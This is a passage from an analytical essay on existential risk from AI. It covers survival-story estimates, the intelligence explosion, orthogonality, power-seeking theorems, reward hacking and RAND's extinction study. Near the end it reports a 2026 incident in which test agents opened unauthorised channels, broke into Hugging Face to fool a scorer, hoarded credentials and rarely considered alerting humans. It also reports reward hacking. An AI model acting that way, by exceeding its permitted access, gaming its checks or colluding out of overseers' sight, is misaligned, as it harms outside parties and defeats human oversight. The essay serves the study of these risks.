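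This reply makes their claim easier to defend but also weaker. If alignment has a 90% chance of success and the other three layers each have a 50% chance, the risk is 1.25%, well below their 5%. A good argument that alignment is likely to succeed could therefore undermine their main conclusion without showing that success is certain.

Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, thinks the method may overestimate the risk because it leaves out some ways to survive. He is especially interested in a world with many superhuman systems, in which aligned ones might restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story. If half of all such systems turn out to be aligned, for example, humanity has a 50% chance of survival when there is only one system. If there are many and they bargain with each other, the aligned ones might secure about half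 of the world's resources, enough for humanity to live on. But the systems might fight instead, and misaligned ones might easily kill everyone despite the opposition. Aligned systems might also be weaker, if making them safe had reduced their abilities.

A fifth layer that worked half the time would reduce the moderate optimist's 6.25% to about 3.1%. Dung contrasts the survival stories with Carlsmith's older method, which asks what would have to be true for AI to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound on the risk because disaster could come in ways he has not listed, and the survival stories give an upper bound because there could be unlisted ways to survive. Dung suggests using both. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle, though they doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the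 usual reasons for staying away, which works well if the list is nearly complete. But people know a great deal about why friends miss parties, and they have never seen a civilisation deal with superintelligence. The bounds also hold only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right, and comparing them requires using the same period and the same definition of catastrophe.

Two other commentators, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that anger at rapid automation could bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues know of few precedents. One is New Jersey's law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. But the Luddites failed to stop the machines they opposed, and labour unrest has usually caused only delays. Unemployed workers in the United States would also have little influence over policy in China.

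### Possible, likely enough to act on, or the default

People who say that AI poses an existential risk may mean that a catastrophe is possible, that it is likely enough to justify precautions, or that it will happen unless something unusual prevents it. These three claims rest on the same premises but require them to have very different probabilities.

Showing that a catastrophe is possible only requires showing that all the premises could be true together, given what people know about AI and the world. Even the strong optimist, who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, accepts that a catastrophe is possible. Denying this would require something close to proof that a premise is false, such as a law of nature that rules out AI of the required ability. A coherent story about how AI could take over supports the claim that a catastrophe is possible, but adding detail does not make the story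 more probable.

Whether the risk is high enough to act on depends on how much the action would help and what drawbacks it would have. If a precaution removed a tenth of a 5% risk, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the precaution would save 40 million lives on average, before counting any future generations. If the risk were only 0.05%, the same precaution would still save 400,000. Effective measures with few drawbacks therefore make sense even on quite sceptical estimates. A long halt to AI development would need a stronger case, because it would also delay any benefits of AI, such as life-saving medicines.

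Some people prefer a precautionary principle, which tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. The principle doesn't specify what likelihood is "suitable". In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Kate Vredenburgh considers how it applies to dangers that build up gradually. If each of 100 new systems added 0.05 percentage points to the risk, none would look alarming, but together they would add five points. A regulator who judged each system separately might approve them all.

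The claim that catastrophe is the default is much stronger. For Carlsmith's six premises to make catastrophe more likely than not, their conditional probabilities would have to average about 89%, and for a 90% chance of catastrophe, more than 98%. In the survival stories, each of the four layers would have to fail at least 84% of the time to make destruction more likely than survival.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a claim of this strength in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his comments on Carlsmith, Soares gives one reason for it, which is that humanity can survive only by making sure that no AI system anywhere can destroy it, perhaps by using a safe system to stop dangerous ones. He adds that a misaligned system needs only one method that works and can be far less careful about the damage it does. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025)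 consider the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom, but complain that it lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, but a claim this strong needs evidence for every step.

The book's title makes a conditional claim, so it should be compared with other estimates of the risk if someone builds such systems. Carlsmith's original figures imply a risk of about 8% by 2070 if these systems become feasible. Soares's figures for the three-premise version imply about 90%. He would give humanity much better odds if the technology arrived after 2070, because researchers would have more time to prepare.

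## Could AI become powerful enough to decide humanity's future?

A misaligned AI can't cause an existential catastrophe unless it can overcome human resistance. Carlsmith's first premise is that developers will be able to build systems with the necessary abilities at an affordable cost. AI might become that powerful if a single system became far more capable than any human, or if people ran an enormous number of systems that were each about as good as a human expert.

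### One superior system or very many ordinary ones

A single superior system would get its power from thinking better than others. It might invent technology that nobody else understood or find strategies that its opponents could not foresee. People who expect such a system usually imagine it as far more intelligent than humans. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discusses a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

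The other way depends on numbers. An engineer needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, and the next engineer has to start again from the beginning. An AI model is expensive to train, but afterwards its developer can copy it as a file and run as many copies as there are chips to run them on. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model that is as good as a competent engineer, and each copy works five times as fast as a person and never stops. A week has 168 hours, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so the copies do as much work as

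100,000 × 4.2 × 5 = 2.1 million engineers

The copies can also share what they learn. If one finds a better method, it can send the others a note, or the developer can train the method into the next version of the model. This can be faster than in a human profession, where a new technique may take years to spread.

The figure of 2.1 million is too high, because many tasks consist of steps that must be done in order, and extra workers do little to shorten those. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so all 100,000 may agree on a wrong answer that a more varied group of people would have caught. Speed is no substitute for ability either; the computer scientist Toby Walsh has pointed out that a dog that thought faster still could not play chess. This is a good reason to doubt that faster chips alone would produce superintelligence, but it matters less here because these copies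 are already as good as human experts.

The two routes may also turn into one. If the 2.1 million engineers worked on AI, they might build the superior system.

### The intelligence explosion as a feedback loop

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is a loop in which AI improves AI. For each improvement to speed up the next, AI must be able to do AI research, and better AI must be better at that research. The extra research must also lead to extra progress, which it won't if everyone is waiting for new chips or slow experiments. Finally, AI must get better at finding improvements at least as fast as they become harder to find.

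Simple arithmetic shows how the last condition works. Suppose that every time AI's ability doubles, the amount of effective research effort rises by a factor g, and that the next doubling takes f times as much effort as the last one did. Each doubling then takes f/g times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year:

| f/g | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
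| 0.75 | 9 months | 3.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.33 | 16 months | 50 years |

Ten doublings would make a system about a thousand times as capable, if capability can be measured on such a scale. In the first row, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years, so some physical limit would have to end the process. In the last row, AI keeps improving itself, but more and more slowly, and there is no intelligence explosion.

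An explosion is therefore possible even with diminishing returns, which mean only that f is greater than 1. The loop still accelerates as long as g is greater than f. The ratio can also change. AI might improve explosively for three or four doublings, then slow down once it has used up the easy discoveries. It could still end up well ahead of people.

Bostrom describes the loop with a similar fraction. The rate at which intelligence improves equals "optimisation power", the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of improvement takes. If design effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster still. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and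 approaches infinity at 18 months.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controls their fate. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. He thinks a claim about such extreme and sustained growth needs exceptionally strong evidence. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed instead.

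Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad thinks researchers find the easier ideas first and the remaining problems are harder, so machine researchers would face the same difficulty.

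The chip figures are less discouraging when spread over the whole period. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each took only about 14% more effort than the one before (f was about 1.14, in the terms used above). If AI followed the same pattern, the loop would accelerate whenever a doubling of AI's ability raised research effort by more than 14%. Thorstad would reply that intelligence is harder to improve than chips. He may be right, but then his objection depends on how much harder it is, and his examples don't establish that.

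His argument from bottlenecks is stronger. If a process has several parts and some of them can't go faster, those parts limit the whole. When a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did 90% of research work a hundred times as fast and could not speed up the other 10%, research as a whole would be only about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could make it at most ten times as fast. Some of the slow parts are physical, such as mining, building factories and generating electricity, which Thorstad mentions. Thorstad also notes that the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. An intelligence explosion based only on better software would not need new factories, but researchers would still have to test their ideas on the chips they had.

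Thorstad's last objection is that vast increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which performance grew linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

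Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score ten points for every one the weaker player scores. If a player's rating rises by the same amount every year, the player's odds against a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor every year, so one can call the same progress linear or exponential. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure that shows exponential growth, but they have found it hard to agree on one. Even if they did, a measure of test performance would be weak evidence of how much power an AI could gain.

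Thorstad then examines the two best-known philosophical defences of the hypothesis. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, and gave the example of Turing, whose small advantage in intelligence over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very start of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were, in his view, more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. Bostrom assumed that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort had grown enormously. Both criticisms are sound and leave the hypothesis without good support from the evidence of that time.

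If Thorstad is right, a sudden takeover by one superior system is much less likely. Slower progress gives people time to react and rival systems time to compete. It also makes early safety work less urgent, because that work may not fit the technology that eventually arrives, though this point is harder to make now than it was in 2024. Thorstad acknowledges that arguments such as Carlsmith's do not depend on an intelligence explosion, but thinks they have other problems.

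### AI research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, as well as staff surveys and data on computing power, and held about 15 interviews.

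METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many test scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

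Better AI has therefore already sped up the making of better AI, so part of Good's loop is working, though people still run it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* stresses that Anthropic's researchers remain in control and use the models mainly as assistants, while METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. A doubling of speed also doesn't prove that the loop will keep accelerating, because research might double in speed when assistants first become really useful and then stay at that speed.

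The index may exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which the company's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate is compatible with research being only twice as fast overall. By the bottleneck formula, this would happen if AI did about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest.

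Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on AI companies for access to their models, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement among its own researchers. Faster research also isn't necessarily dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

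Readers drew different conclusions about what comes next. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to do all AI research much sooner than he previously thought, but he has changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

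He divides the loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings made the first link look much stronger to him and the third a little stronger. On the second link, a doubling of speed from extra labour contradicts some economists' view that a fixed supply of computing power would cancel almost all the benefit. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. METR found no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this because its view had changed several times during the study.

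This partly answers Thorstad. Bottlenecks have not stopped the early rounds of the loop, but he was mainly concerned with later ones. Davidson adds that even without an explosion, fully automated research would probably double or triple the pace of progress, which he thinks is more than society can handle.

### Research judgement and paid work

Research involves deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as running them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) aims to measure that judgement separately from programming skill. It uses eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The AI under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every trial, writes and runs the code. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems under the same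 rules, with at least two attempting each problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needs 40 scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and its attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025 the best models' scores have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

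When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time in the same experiment and compared only the quality of the final results, they found no acceleration, with a doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Models have become very quick at matching a good expert, but their lead in the final result is growing much more slowly. This speed makes the second route, with its many expert-level copies, more plausible, but an intelligence explosion would also need results that keep getting better.

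Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by classifying 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. They found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained no such component either, so the problems may have been too small to need one. If so, the result is weaker evidence for sceptics who may see it as a sign that progress will stall.

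*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Its problems fit on one chip, whereas AI companies run huge numbers of chips at once, and a longer run allows more rounds of learning but a larger cluster does not. The problems also have a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of them, two models' results fell by half or more, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. For illustration, they put their growth rate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which raised the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would set off an intelligence explosion from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in real laboratories as on their eight problems.

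For work outside AI research, the most useful figures come from a test introduced in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, and human judges decided whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

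This is a very large change for 13 months, and it is close to what the second route requires, which is AI workers that can replace human ones. But the best agent still fails on most of the projects. The projects are also well defined and end with a file that somebody can inspect. The agent doesn't have to win the client, run a team for a year or deal with a competitor who wants it to fail.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks tests like these are misleading. One popular measure of progress is the length of the tasks AI can complete, counted in the hours a person would need. Naam compared forecasts based on this measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and found that the tasks AI completes there are messier and far shorter. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026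 than the forecasts implied. He had little data from Anthropic, so his findings don't contradict METR's. Both sets of findings fit the idea that AI improves fastest where success is easy to check. Gaining power over people who resist is a very messy task, so test scores probably overstate how close AI is to being able to do it.

### Intelligence and power

A system might outperform people at every intellectual task and still have no power. Walsh observes that the most intelligent people are seldom in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today are born no cleverer than their ancestors of several thousand years ago, but they are vastly more powerful because they have better tools and more knowledge. A program on a server has no army, property or legal standing, and it depends on other people for electricity. On this view, people can let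 AI become very intelligent as long as they are careful about what they allow it to control.

Walsh's observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the gap Chalmers describes, and most clever people are not trying to gain power. The observation does show that power depends on much besides intelligence, including luck, allies and an early start. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a similar weakness, because if tools and knowledge made people powerful, an AI that can use the same tools and learn faster could become powerful in the same way.

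The usual argument that AI could become this powerful is that people will give it resources, so it would not have to seize them. A head of state rules because many people carry out orders, not through physical strength. An AI that manages a company's money can pay people to do physical work, and one that runs a power grid or advises a general has influence without a body. Companies already give AI agents passwords, budgets and permission to change software, and have reasons to give them more. The argument is less speculative because its first steps are ordinary business decisions, but it also depends on people's choices, since they can refuse to hand something over and can sometimes take it back.

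The number of copies of a model also matters. A single adviser that gives bad advice is a problem for one organisation, but if copies of the same model worked in thousands of firms and ministries and pursued the same aim, they would hold a collection of small powers that no human group has ever had. It is uncertain whether the copies would work together. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face found ways to communicate that the company had not foreseen, but that is far from coordinating across competing institutions.

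Thorstad thinks this part of the case needs much more work. Carlsmith lists ways AI could gain power, such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad accepts that AI could use these to cause financial disasters or misfire weapons, but thinks it is far harder to show that they could destroy humanity or permanently end its potential. He cites growing agreement that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

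### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on military strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American, co-author Michael Vermeer explains that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, too widely scattered and too adaptable. They then tried to disprove it by examining three possible means of extinction: nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate. They did not try to estimate the probability of extinction.

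A disaster that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. The RAND researchers concluded that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if AI started it. They could not rule out extinction from pathogens or malicious geoengineering, but thought that causing it either way would be immensely difficult and take a long time, giving people chances to notice and respond.

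They also concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade or deceive people so that they helped it or failed to notice. It would also have to keep running without human maintenance, because society would collapse before the extinction was complete. According to The Sociable's summary of the findings, AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself, but could do considerable damage if people gave it access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions.

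The study is good evidence against the idea that a clever enough machine could easily kill everyone. However, the researchers could only examine methods that people already understand, and a much more able system might find others. Nobody can show that the danger from these unknown methods is real, though, because nobody can describe them.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, argues that the RAND researchers looked at the wrong stage. The group says AI would first have to take control from people, but would then probably keep it and could take as long as it liked, so the time needed to cause extinction would not protect people. The objection is fair, but it assumes the takeover without explaining how AI would achieve it.

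RAND's conditions are also stricter than an existential catastrophe requires, because the permanent disempowerment of humanity counts as an existential catastrophe too. An AI could permanently take control of humanity's future without having a goal of killing anyone. It also would not need to survive without human maintenance, because it could leave people alive to run the power stations and repair the machines.

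## Would powerful AI systems act against human interests?

An AI able to take control of humanity's future might never try to. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises are that developers will find it hard to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, and that some of the systems they release will seek power this way on a very damaging scale. People usually defend these premises by arguing that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, that power is useful for almost any goal, and that developers cannot directly choose what goals a system learns.

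### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. A chess program is a small-scale example. It scores the positions it could reach and picks the move that leads to the best one. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program searches just as deeply but picks moves that help it lose.

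The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. A simple system cannot pursue a goal that is too complicated for it to represent, and an AI whose final goal was to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that an intelligent machine would fail to understand ethics. But if the thesis is true, a machine could be intelligent enough to run the world without being morally good. It might know everything that people have written about cruelty and still have no desire to avoid it.

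In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for existential risk from AI relies on two different notions of intelligence. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They say the first premise is about general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes being able to consider whether one's goals are worth pursuing, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

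Müller and Cannon give the example of a machine whose goal is to win at Go. Instrumental intelligence would let it work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that a bribe might persuade its opponent to play badly. A generally intelligent machine should also be able to consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go, and it might then change its goal. If it can't consider this, they doubt that it has the kind of intelligence needed to escape human control.

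The weak point in this objection is its assumption that a system able to ask the question would act on the answer. A Go machine could write an excellent essay on why human life matters more than a board game, and use the same knowledge to predict its opponents, without giving human life any weight in its own choices. Taking control from people would require understanding them, but not obviously caring about them. An agent that considers changing its goal must also judge the change by some standard, and the standard it already has is its present goal. By that standard, the Go machine has reason not to lose interest in Go, since it would then win fewer games.

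Müller and Cannon are right that the orthogonality thesis can't support the argument for existential risk from AI by itself. People do revise their goals after reflection, and an AI that learned from human writing might do so too, though not necessarily in people's favour. Müller and Cannon claim only that this version of the argument fails, not that AI is safe. Their first premise, that a superintelligence would be out of control, is also stronger than most defenders of the argument need, because the argument requires only a serious chance of that.

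### Machines without instincts

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He argues that evolution combined the two in humans, but engineers don't have to combine them in AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar argument about self-preservation. The orthogonality thesis supports them on this point, because it implies that intelligence doesn't produce a desire for power any more than it produces kindness.

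The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few things, such as resources and staying switched on, help with so many goals that many agents would pursue them without valuing them for their own sake. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable its off switch even though it has no fear of death. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time when nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chances of bringing the coffee are

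- with the switch working: 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%
- with the switch disabled: 95%

Nothing in this calculation depends on coffee, and the result would be similar for a robot that delivered medicine.

In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun argued that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without adding safeguards. If the designer adds a penalty of 10 percentage points for disabling the switch, the robot will leave it alone, since disabling it would then score 85%, less than the 85.5% for leaving it on. But the penalty has to cover every way of avoiding shutdown. Otherwise, the robot might lock the door behind it or wait until everyone has gone out.

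Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −1. The expected value of going ahead is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can stop a bad one, leaving the decision to the owner is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner switch it off. It loses this reason to defer if it becomes sure that it knows what the owner wants, or if the owner often makes mistakes. Designers can use this approach to work against instrumental convergence, but nobody knows how to give a large neural network exactly this kind of uncertainty.

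### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to conflate claims of very different strength. The weakest is that some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue those things. The argument for existential risk needs a still stronger claim, that they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

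Several researchers have tried to express the argument mathematically. The best-known result is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that move between states and collect rewards. Turner and colleagues consider the different ways of assigning a set of rewards to the states, and the best course of action under each assignment.

A small example shows how this works. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it is switched off for good, and if it goes right, it can choose one of three rooms and stay there. The four endings are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and there are 24 possible orders. Going left is best only when being switched off is worth 4, which happens in 6 of the 24. In the other 18, the agent goes right. With n rooms on the right, the share of orders in which it avoids shutdown is

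n / (n + 1)

so with 99 rooms it is 99%.

An agent with no instincts and an arbitrary goal will usually avoid shutdown, because staying on leaves many outcomes open and shutdown leaves only one. This is a good answer to Pinker and LeCun.

The theorem does not show that the agent would harm anybody. The rooms in the example contain no people, so an agent that goes right takes nothing from anyone. Thorstad objects that such theorems establish a different premise from the one the argument needs, because keeping options open is not the same as seizing power. The 75% figure is also not the probability that a real system would resist shutdown. It is calculated by weighting every order of the rewards equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random. They could set the reward for switching off on request to 4, and the agent would then go left. Thorstad says that a result that assumes nothing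 about the designers shows at most that they need to use some judgement. He adds that a threat is not lasting if it has a simple technical fix.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has examined what follows if one assumes almost nothing about an agent's goals. He finds a bias towards choices that keep options open, preserve the agent's present goals, or leave less to chance. The last bias arises because a gamble averages good and bad outcomes, so it is less often the best choice available. He finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources. As Thorstad remarks, it is hard to prove anything from no assumptions, so a case for catastrophic power-seeking has to include claims about the goals that real training produces.

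In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, a superintelligent agent divides its resources among regions of the universe and tries to maximise their total value. Roughly, it is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. That would be disastrous for anyone living there. But the model can't establish whether a real AI would be indifferent to the places where people live.

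Thorstad's remaining objections are about how these theorems model the agent. The agent is supposed to be clever enough to defeat humanity, yet the theorems model it with simple forms of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), which most psychologists consider inadequate even for human thought. He calls this the wise fool problem. The theorems also leave out morality. Existing AI systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, so he argues it would be surprising if a superintelligence did not understand that disempowering humanity is wrong. Anyone who expects it to do so anyway has to explain why that understanding would not restrain it.

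### How training can instil the wrong goal

Designers cannot simply choose safe goals for an AI system, because training leaves it with whatever tendencies produced good scores.

Sometimes the score fails to measure what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an earlier agent that played a boat-racing game and learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. The problem grows as systems become more capable, because they find shortcuts that a weaker system would miss. In a recent case at OpenAI, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

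An AI system that scores well in training may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. They trained an agent to get the coin and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agent still avoided obstacles well, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Scores from the original levels could not have revealed the mistake, because getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward. An advanced AI might similarly learn to win approval instead of doing what people would approve of if they knew all the facts. Both goals would produce the same behavior until the AI became able to deceive the people who judged it.

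An unintended goal is not always dangerous. An agent whose unintended goal is to run to the right, for example, is merely useless. An unintended goal adds to existential risk only if it gives the system a strong reason to gain power and nothing else the system has learned holds it back.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on 898 tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI, examined over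 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the specified way, which makes those tasks impossible. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among them. Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But they had read that a scorer would check how they got their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers straight away, and the attack did not improve their scores.

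METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials for general use | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
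| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that aimed to get infrastructure or credentials in general are a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. They collected these things because many agents with different tasks could use them, which is the theory's explanation for this behavior.

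The agents did not act as if they had a survival instinct. Several volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs so the others could learn about the scorer. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were probably close to zero anyway and that the sacrifice was rational. Pinker and LeCun were right that machines need not value their own survival, but these agents broke into another company's systems even without a survival instinct.

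The transcripts also provide evidence on whether moral understanding restrains an AI. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but this very rarely changed what they did. A few refused to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it regarded this as manipulation. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to. These agents knew the relevant moral considerations but mostly gave them little weight, a possibility that Müller and Cannon's objection overlooks. This falls well short of showing that they would knowingly disempower humanity.

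OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents cheated in complex ways more and more often, and the training reinforced the cheating. Unauthorised communication also increased, which OpenAI attributes to earlier training in teamwork. The company had trained the model to be highly persistent and diligent, according to its technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop. Persistence and teamwork are useful in an assistant, but the agents also showed them in a situation where OpenAI did not want them.

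METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part, to read most of the material. METR noticed that this model often adopted the agent's point of view uncritically, so the agents' motives may look more innocent than they were.

### Anthropic's four incidents

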